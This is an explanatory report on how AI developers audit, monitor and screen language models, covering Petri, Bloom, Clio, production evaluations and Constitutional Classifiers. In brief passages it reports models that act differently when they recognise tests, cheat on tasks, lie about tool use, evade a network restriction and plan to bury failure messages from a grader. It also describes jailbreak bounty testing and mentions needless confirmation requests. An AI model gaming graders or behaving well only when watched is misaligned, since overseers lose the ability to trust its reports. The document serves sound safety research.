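Because all five judges scored the same transcripts, the researchers could distinguish a judge that was lenient toward every model from one that favoured particular models. OpenAI's o4-mini gave every target low scores for misaligned behaviour, which makes all the models look safer but has little effect on their ranking. GPT-5's scores were close to the other judges' on most targets, but it was more lenient than they were toward GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, all made by its own developer. This kind of favouritism can change which company's model ranks higher.

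The researchers describe the evidence of bias as slight. GPT-5 might conceivably have read the OpenAI transcripts more accurately than the other judges, and only human scores for those transcripts could show whether it did. However, the pattern fits the self-preference that OpenAI's researchers suspected in their GDPval grader. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that some studies have found AI graders favouring their own model family. It recommends checking each grader's reliability on the specific task.

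Averaging five judges cuts the effect of GPT-5's bias to a fifth. But two of the five came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so averaging would cut the effect of a bias shared by both of one developer's judges only to two-fifths. Using one judge from each of several developers, as later versions of Petri do, is better.

### Why the scores mean little on their own

Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they average over many seeds that give the target no opportunity for the behaviour being scored. Suppose 10 of the 111 seeds let the target resist being shut down. It resists in five of them, scoring the maximum of 1 each time and 0 on every other seed, so its average for self-preservation is 5/111, or about 0.045. If a researcher replaces ten unrelated seeds with ten more about shutdown and the target resists in half of those too, the average doubles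 to about 0.09, although the model has not changed.

Scores can therefore show that one model did worse than another on the same seeds, with the same auditors and judges, but not how often either will misbehave in use. A passing score of, say, 0.05 is meaningful only in relation to the seeds used in the test.

### Bloom's test against human scores

Developers who have found a worrying behaviour usually want to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and collaborators, describes a tool for measuring this. A person describes one behaviour, and a model analyses the description and writes many scenarios that might bring it out. An agent then plays out each scenario, and a judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. The agent does not rewind a conversation to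 try again, so repeated attempts do not affect the rate, but the choice of scenarios still does.

To test the judging, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Anthropic published these rank correlations with the human scores, among others:

| Judge | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
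| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.1 and from about 0.54 to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sample is large enough to show that Opus 4.1 ordered the transcripts much as the researchers did, and that o4-mini was a poor choice with these instructions. But with only three to four transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours, it gives almost no evidence of how well Opus 4.1 judges any particular behaviour.

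The comparison between developers also probably favours Claude, as the researchers acknowledge, because they refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that Claude models made. GPT-5 might do much better with instructions tuned to its own mistakes. The people who refined the judge also scored the transcripts, so the judge's high agreement with them may partly reflect their particular understanding of each behaviour.

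A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't test the cut-off of 7 either. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1's scores matched people's best at the two extremes, where agreement matters most for the elicitation rate. The researchers found no consistent cause for the few cases where the model's score was low and the person's was high, or the reverse. Some of these transcripts were full of technical jargon, and others were borderline.

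Judges also scored 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Sonnet 4 is therefore the more consistent judge, but not necessarily the more accurate one.

### Planted behaviours

Another way to test an auditor is to give a model a known flaw and see whether the auditor detects it. This avoids human scoring, because the researchers know which model has the flaw. Gupta and colleagues used ten quirks from Anthropic's 2025 work on auditing agents, including flattery, excessive emotional bonding and deliberately poor research work. For each quirk, they gave a Claude model hidden instructions to display it, ran 50 conversations with that version and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. Neither the agent running the conversations nor the judge saw the hidden instructions.

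Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. For a quirk that made the model defend objects, the elicitation rate rose from nearly 0% in the ordinary model to about 70% in the altered one. Bloom found no difference for the tenth quirk, self-promotion. The researchers read those transcripts and confirmed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

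This is better evidence than the 40 scored transcripts, but it is narrower. Bloom received a description of each quirk in advance, so the test shows that it can measure a known behaviour, not that an auditor can discover an unknown one. Hidden instructions also tend to produce frequent, obvious behaviour. If a flaw appeared in only 1% of conversations, a run of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%.

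The choice of agent also affects whether a flaw shows up, so an audit may find nothing because the auditor is weak. Gupta and colleagues had four agents run the same scenarios on some of the altered models. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, a model meant to become increasingly peppy scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points when the other agents ran them. Petri's pilot had a cruder problem, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as auditor, confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts.

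### When the target recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better under test will look safer than it is. Bloom produced some evidence that this happens. When the researchers removed transcripts that were unrealistic or showed evaluation awareness, the behaviours they were looking for appeared more often in the rest.

Simulated conversations contain many clues that they are not real. Some of Petri's early scenarios used dates from 2024, before the target's training data ended. The researchers had told the auditor to write users' messages in lowercase with inconsistent spelling, but its style still differed noticeably from that of real users. Compared with them, it used the word "curious" 233 times as often and "genuine" 183 times as often, and it asked 5.8 times as many questions.

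Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) introduced two remedies. The first was a *realism classifier*, an AI model that checks everything the auditor is about to send and sends back anything that seems implausible to be rewritten. The second was a manual revision of the seeds, in which the researchers added specific names and places, removed wording that advertised a lack of oversight, and moved the opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation.

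Neither remedy can remove every clue. To learn whether a model would misuse unusual authority, an auditor has to give it unusual authority, which is suspicious in itself. The researchers therefore tried to remove only avoidable clues, such as users who behave strangely or tools that return inconsistent results.

The researchers tested the changes on ten targets, using two auditors and three judges from different developers, and measured how much the targets' outputs referred to being tested. On Claude models, the median drop was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. If the two changes worked independently, the combined drop would be about 1 − 0.783 × 0.628, or 51%. This is close to the measured figure, so the changes seem to address mostly different clues. Even with both, about half of the expressed awareness remained. The researchers expect that unexpressed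 awareness also fell but have no firm evidence of it, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The remedies also led several targets to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging by the transcripts, some seem to have missed the opportunity because it was now less conspicuous, so a lower score could easily be mistaken for better behaviour. Scores for misaligned behaviour otherwise stayed about the same for most targets. Perhaps evaluation awareness was having little effect on them, or perhaps enough of it remained to keep them behaving well.

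Making tests more realistic takes extra work, and Petri doesn't do all of it by default. The nonprofit Meridian Labs, which works with UK AISI, now maintains the tool. According to Meridian Labs' documentation for *Inspect Petri*, the realism filter is off unless the user turns it on.

### How audits inform a release

Anthropic publishes its audit results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes an internal audit much larger than Petri's pilot. Two auditors each pursued about 1,300 mostly handwritten scenarios, 2,600 sessions in total. One auditor was Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The other was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, which made it better at playing people with bad intentions. Some sessions gave the target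 real software tools on an isolated computer, and some started from records of real work inside the company.

In the audit, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures, including being more honest and using tools less recklessly. But it occasionally helped simulated users with extreme requests, such as developing biological weapons. Anthropic released the model anyway and relies on separate safeguards to block such requests. The audit therefore helped Anthropic decide which other protections the model needed, as well as whether it was fit for release.

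To compare Opus 4.8 with other companies' models, Meridian Labs and UK AISI ran Petri 3.0 with 346 seeds, using auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI and judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 had the best results of any publicly available model on nearly all six reported measures. The testers also searched transcripts for serious attempts to undermine AI safety measures and found one clear case, in which Opus 4.8 followed instructions from another AI system.

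UK AISI separately tested an early version of Opus 4.8 as a research agent inside a simulated AI company. The model never sabotaged safety research on its own initiative. In another test, the institute inserted the beginning of a sabotage attempt into the record, as if it were the model's own work. Opus 4.8 continued the attempt 1% of the time, compared with 0% for Opus 4.7 and 7% for Mythos Preview. UK AISI advised caution about these results because it had covered few scenarios, the inserted records were artificial, and the model could recognise the tests.

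Audits were only part of the evidence for the release. Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of new models, and found that Opus 4.8 had tried to get around a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At that rate, a random sample of 2,600 sessions would contain fewer than 0.26 cases on average, so an audit of that size would probably find none. Audits compensate by focusing on situations likely to provoke trouble, but someone has to think of those situations first. Monitoring also uncovered an incident that few scenario writers would have thought of. An AI grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests had failed, and the model planned to produce so much clean output that the word "failed" would drop out of the part of the record the grader could read.

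### How much evaluation awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic also asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely each transcript in a set was to be a synthetic test. The model easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones. Anthropic called this concerning because it had worked harder to make these simulations realistic than it had for most others. The model had more trouble with sessions that were mainly real work with a few simulated turns added at the end. In UK AISI's tests, it distinguished real tasks from synthetic copies with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

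A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or behave differently because of it. To measure the effect on behaviour, Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested, and the model's behaviour changed only modestly. Anthropic also reported modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. However, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

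Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are versions of the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

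The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic measures models' awareness of being tested but not its effect on their behavior. For its recent system cards, Anthropic has had an AI investigator examine each model's internal activity during audits, and a judge score the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with such scores was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model that double-checks its work because it might be in a test would count the same as one that decides not to deceive the user.

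A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

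The researcher calls these results very tentative. They come from one task and a couple of days' work, and telling a model that it is in a test is more obvious than the clues in a typical audit. But they also show how a model's score could improve for the wrong reason. Fable 5.2 cheated on only about 10% of attempts across a set of such tasks, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice suspects that it lies about its work and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, Fable 5.2 cheated less mostly because it is better at recognising tasks designed to tempt it.

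The earlier findings of modest effects may well have been correct for the models studied, but they are a poor basis for trusting an audit of a newer model. Developers need to measure the effect again for each release. Adding and removing a sentence about testing is an easy way to start, since it requires no access to the model's internals.

### Shared blind spots

In Anthropic's internal audit of Opus 4.8, Claude models wrote the users' messages, invented most of the tools, produced the behaviour under test and scored it. Models that share a developer and much of their training may also share assumptions about what counts as normal. An auditor might then never try the situation in which the target fails, and if it did, a judge might not recognise the failure.

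Petri's pilot provides some evidence for this concern. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did, and GPT-5 judged its own developer's models more leniently. Using auditors and judges from several companies helps, but probably less than you would expect from their number, as with panels of chatbot judges.

Audits within one model family can still produce unwelcome results. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had slightly regressed on overall misaligned behaviour. For Opus 4.8, the company had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment assessment with staff's internal discussions. Mythos Preview rated the draft broadly accurate but flagged that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model behaved well just to satisfy its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. These examples show that Claude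 models can criticise one another on matters people have already considered, but they are much weaker evidence that the models would catch failures nobody has thought of.

The main argument for AI auditors is that they can cover more situations than people ever could. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building one experiment on how models use their written reasoning, then recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. With Bloom, Gupta and colleagues designed and ran tests of four behaviours on 16 models in a few days. Without such tools, developers would mostly have to choose between a few carefully built tests and none. Even a mediocre auditor is valuable if it leads people to one serious problem they would otherwise have missed, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read a transcript.

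The same reasoning doesn't apply to a clean result. Researchers usually read the transcripts with the worst scores, so they see the judge's false alarms but not the failures it overlooked. To find those, they also need to read a random sample of the transcripts the judge considered harmless. If they read 300 and find no serious failure, the judge has probably missed serious failures in fewer than 1% of the transcripts it considered harmless. But this sample can't reveal failures in situations the auditor never created. To test for these, developers could plant flaws without telling the people running the audit what to look for. They can also learn from failures that audits did not predict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

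## AI judges that search real conversations for failures

Once people are using a model, their conversations contain failures that no auditor thought to test for. These are hard to find, because people send a popular chatbot millions of messages a day, most of the answers are fine, and privacy rules limit who may read the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have AI judges go through past conversations and report what went wrong. The judges are good at discovering kinds of failure but much less reliable for counting how often each kind occurs, because people have checked few of their verdicts on ordinary conversations.

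### Starting from the user's mood

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI that starts from users' reactions. Without being told which failures to expect, AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. A judge then considers whether the assistant caused the change, quotes the evidence and explains what went wrong. Finally, AI models group the findings into themes.

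In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The assistant assumed whole rows and wrote the macro without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, then came back annoyed and said it had deleted all their data. The judge concluded that the assistant should have asked first or written something less destructive. A judge that saw only the macro could easily have missed the problem, since the code matched one reading of the request.

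In one conversation, a user lost their data, but the assistant's behavior was only a minor violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Looking first at the effect on users can therefore reveal harm that counts as minor under the rules. In another conversation, the assistant kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do. The user waited for hours before it admitted this.

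Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. Mood is therefore a useful clue, but checking only these conversations could miss most of the violations. For example, if mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would contain only about 10% of all violations. The true share depends on how often mood worsens, which Sheahan doesn't report. Sheahan also doesn't say how the violations were identified. If AI judges identified them, the ratio may be too high, because a user's complaint can point the judge to the violation.

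### How good the judges are

To test the judges, Sheahan built an offline test set from real conversations and from attempts by human testers to provoke bad behaviour. The set included harmless conversations, but bad ones made up a much larger share than in normal use. The judges rated the severity of any problem from 0 (none) to 7, and Sheahan compared their ratings with those of human experts.

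GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1, on both F1 and agreement with experts' severity ratings. Newer judges had higher F1 scores mainly because they found more of the real problems. Giving a judge more time to think also helped, but less than using a better model. Sheahan concludes that o1, which was only about a year old, was not capable enough for this work.

The test shows which judge is better, but its precision figures don't apply to live traffic, where bad conversations are much rarer. Recall might not carry over either, because failures that testers provoke may be more obvious than those users run into. To measure live precision, people need to read a random sample of the conversations the judge flags.

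As a further check, the judges were used to compare conversations with different models. They found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o but also less likely to say untrue things, which matched earlier reports from users and OpenAI. This suggests that the judges' findings are meaningful in aggregate, but it is weak evidence that any single verdict is right.

### Failures that upset nobody

A user who believes a false answer has no reason to be annoyed, and flattery may even improve a user's mood. If the macro had deleted a few rows that the user didn't check until a month later, the conversation would have ended pleasantly. Someone who gives up and closes the window leaves no reaction. When the assistant helps a user harm someone else, the person harmed isn't in the conversation to object.

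The search did find one case of possible harm to someone else, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. A user wanted help rewriting increasingly desperate messages that asked another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge examined the conversation because it took the distress in the messages as a sign that the user might be upset. The search would probably have missed a scammer who wrote calmer messages.

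Mood can also suggest a failure where there was none, because people get annoyed when an assistant rightly refuses a request or tells them they are mistaken. The judge's second step, looking for a fault by the assistant, is meant to filter these cases out. Another way to choose conversations is OpenAI's LASER method, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out those most worth evaluating.

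### Looking for patterns across conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an Anthropic tool that looks for patterns across many conversations instead of judging them one at a time. It works as follows:

1. A small model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
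3. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A larger model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

A model also sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands of narrower ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49 at 2024 prices.

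Clio can find abuse that no single conversation reveals. It once grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a judge reading them one by one would probably have passed them all. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and banned it. For safety work like this, Anthropic removes the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It doesn't ban anyone based on Clio's groups alone.

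Clio relies on patterns across conversations, so it can miss isolated failures. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It would probably have missed the macro that deleted a user's data, because it would have grouped that conversation with many ordinary requests for help with spreadsheets.

### How accurate Clio is

The researchers tested Clio's steps by hand, then ran the whole system on artificial conversations whose topics they knew.

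| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate summaries, 100 random conversations | 93% |
| Accurate summaries, 100 conversations flagged as possibly harmful | 98% |
| Conversations that clearly belonged in their group | about 97% |
| Rank correlation with people's ratings of how concerning a conversation was | 0.84 |
| Correct topic, 19,476 artificial ordinary conversations | 94% |
| Correct topic, 19,488 artificial harmful conversations | 84% |

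Tamkin and colleagues report the first two results together as 96%, but the 93% result is more relevant to ordinary traffic. Most mistakes were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left some topics out. The artificial conversations may have been easier to sort than real ones, because Claude models both wrote and sorted them. Accuracy was lower on harmful topics partly because Claude was evasive about them and partly because some categories overlapped.

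The correlation of 0.84 is respectable, but it comes from the same 200 conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged. Ranking such a varied set is easier than ranking ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless. Tamkin and colleagues treated these AI ratings as correct when looking for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. They found plausible errors, such as classifiers that flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but where the ratings and a classifier disagreed, either could have been wrong.

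Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from spring 2026 (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and saw only the grouped results. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there failed on Claude conversations.

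Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) notes that Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to the topics of conversations. The original researchers never validated Clio's judgments of how the model behaved or how users felt, which are the judgments needed to find failures.

Anthropic also warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one. Claude tends to assume the worst in its descriptions too, and may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", partly because the instructions encourage it to describe harm clearly. Anthropic recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable" and advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. A developer who wants a rate should instead have a model sort conversations into fixed categories.

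One of the outside groups, at the University of Oxford, studied users' feelings. Its early results suggest that people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. If so, a search for failures based on users' mood will pick up many justified refusals and miss harmful flattery. But the finding depends on judgments of emotion that the original tests of Clio didn't cover.

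Clio's privacy protection also relies on AI judgments. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an AI auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. In 2026, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data Anthropic was about to publish, but failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from artificial medical chats in a local copy of the system. They conclude that such protections are not enough against a determined attacker.

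### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Past conversations can also help developers predict a model's failures before they release it. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this approach, which they call *production evaluations*, in December 2025. They take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. AI judges look through the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and then count how often each known kind occurs. After release, the same judges repeat the count on real traffic so the developer can check the forecast.

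The conversations are real, so they give the model few signs that it is being tested. An AI detector classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for live traffic (5.4%). For traditional evaluations, the share was at least 98.9%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as cases per 100,000 replies.

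| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and OpenAI could have known from it that the problem was about to triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Calculator hacking turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted.

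The researchers compared forecasts from production evaluations with those from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as hate or violence, because the existing tests cover nothing else. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, production evaluations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing tests in 7 of 13 (54%). But developers don't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, the gap was smaller, with production evaluations correct in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

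Assuming that rates would not change was a harder baseline to beat. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that their method would beat it for GPT-5.4, but it didn't. The method did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it had the smaller error on 8. Production evaluations are therefore most useful for warning developers about large changes, which are the ones they most need to know about.

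Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across three models. Some behaviours are always common and others always rare, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Based on the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test set-up and the real product. The researchers showed this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which would have reproduced the real rates if the set-up had been perfect. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, a difference in how they generated the replies.

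Tools are a harder problem, because an unreleased model can't safely edit files or send requests on live systems. For coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could use the original code and records of past tool calls, an AI detector could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

Good forecasts would not show that the rates are correct. The same AI judges produce both the forecast and the figure after release, so a mistake they make consistently appears in both and doesn't count as a forecasting error. Rates for rare behaviours are especially vulnerable to false alarms. The judges flagged extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If they wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 40,000, more than half of those flags would be wrong.

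### Finding human feedback or replacing it

In Sheahan's search, the most important feedback still came from the user who lost their data, whose complaint was the evidence that something had gone wrong. The AI judge found that complaint among millions of conversations and worked out its cause, which an employee would otherwise have had to do.

Reading users' reactions in the conversation includes people who would never fill in a survey. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a workshop participant's warning that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Reading reactions still over-represents users who complain, though, and the judge has to guess what they feel.

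Production evaluations do replace human feedback. No user sees the new model's reply, so an AI judge has to recognise failures without a user's reaction. If a new model wrote the same macro in a replayed conversation, there would be no angry message to reveal the mistake. But the judge can look for failures that users wouldn't notice. For some behaviours, it also reads the model's private reasoning, which may contain doubts about a claim that the reply presents as true.

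The two methods work best together. Users' complaints can reveal a kind of failure that developers had overlooked, and developers can then instruct a judge to look for it in every conversation, including those where nobody complained. For example, Sheahan found false promises of background work, which are also among the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues track. Clio's groups can also suggest new categories of failure.

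### Missing labels and drift

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers to list the obstacles to monitoring AI systems in use. One is that reference labels, the correct answers, are often late, expensive or unavailable for live traffic, so evaluators have nothing to check the AI's verdicts against. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked around this with selected test sets, artificial conversations and small samples checked by hand.

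Labelling a random sample of conversations would solve the problem for common failures but not for rare ones. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, people would have to read nearly 29,000 replies to find about ten cases. Sampling flagged and unflagged replies separately requires less reading, but a small sample of unflagged replies can still miss rare failures, so the estimate of how many the judge overlooked will be rough.

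Another obstacle is *drift*, a gradual change in how a system performs or in what people use it for. Williams and colleagues found that drift matters even over a few months. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed when OpenAI replaced the model. Some of this variation probably came from changes in the instructions OpenAI gave the model, and some from changes in what users asked. A developer who compared one week before a release with one week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

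The judge's grading can also change if the developer updates the judge or changes its instructions. Developers can check for this by having it regularly regrade the same set of old conversations and seeing whether the grades change. If the grades stay the same but the rate of failures it finds in live conversations rises, the cause is the model or its users. Developers can then tell which by having the current model answer a fixed set of old prompts, which rules out changes in what users ask.

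### The European duty to monitor

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and to use the findings to manage risks (Gauci, 2026, *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*). High-risk uses include sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. The duty therefore doesn't cover most ordinary chatbot conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic choose to search.

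The EU has recently postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for systems that count as high-risk because of their use now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament.

The start date for the monitoring duty is slightly less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the monitoring duty is in a different chapter. But those sections include the rules defining which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has no practical effect until those rules apply.

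Gauci points out that the law requires monitoring, but there are no agreed methods or measures for it yet. The delay gives standards bodies more time to develop them, but methods designed for chatbots will only partly help. A hiring tool may wrongly reject applicants who never talked to it, and searching its conversations would not find their complaints. The provider would need people to reassess a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the tool's decision.

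## Classifiers that screen requests and answers as they happen

Searching past conversations can show a developer what went wrong, but by then a user may already have instructions for making a weapon. To stop such answers in time, developers use *classifiers*, AI models that score each request and answer during the conversation and block anything that scores above a threshold. This section mainly covers Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard mostly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They learn from labelled examples produced by an AI model instead of human moderators. The current version refuses very little ordinary traffic and has held up well against paid testers, but no one knows how many harmful exchanges it misses in real use.

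### From written rules to labelled examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a list of rules in plain language, which they call a constitution. In Constitutional AI, written principles shaped the assistant itself. Here the rules shape a separate model that guards it. They cover forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The process then has four steps:

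1. A model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any examples in which the first one refused anyway.
3. Models translate and paraphrase the examples, and add *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
4. The researchers mix in harmless texts from contractors and train the classifier on the result.

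People write the rules, and a model then gets a category and writes a text to fit it. The category becomes the text's label, whereas a human moderator would read the text before deciding whether it breaks the rules. Researchers can have as many examples as they want of texts that break the rules and texts that don't, but a label is wrong whenever the text doesn't fit its category.

A classifier needs rules about allowed content because most topics include both allowed and prohibited content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available classifier built in a similar way, gives cyber abuse as an example. A classifier that learned only the topic would also block people who defend computer systems.

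The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the request. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each *token* (a word or part of a word), estimated the probability that the full answer would be harmful. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, an answer about cleaning products might score 0.05 after two sentences. If it then moved on to purifying a restricted chemical, the score would climb, and the system would cut the answer off at the first token above 0.8. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the classifier has to react early. For this reason, the researchers trained it to predict, at every point in an answer, whether the finished answer would be labeled harmful.

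### The 2025 version

In the first large test of such classifiers, an estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying to make a model guarded by them answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the model answering all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much to be practical as a product.

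Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with many more rules about allowed content. On artificial jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions, these cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal figure is rough because it represents only 19 conversations, and it can't be paired with the results of the human testing, which used the earlier system. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bounty programme found one *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field.

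An AI judge used a rubric to determine which attempts had succeeded, and this grading was the weakest part of the test. Some testers earned points with very long answers full of loosely related detail, so the scores probably overstated how much harmful information they had obtained. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

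### A cheap check before an expensive one

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the request classifier with one that reads the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but screening took 50% more computing. To reduce this, the researchers added a first check that uses less computing. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second check instead of refusing them, so a false alarm at the first check uses some extra computing but doesn't bother the user.

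If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange and passes a share $p$ to a second check costing $c_2$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

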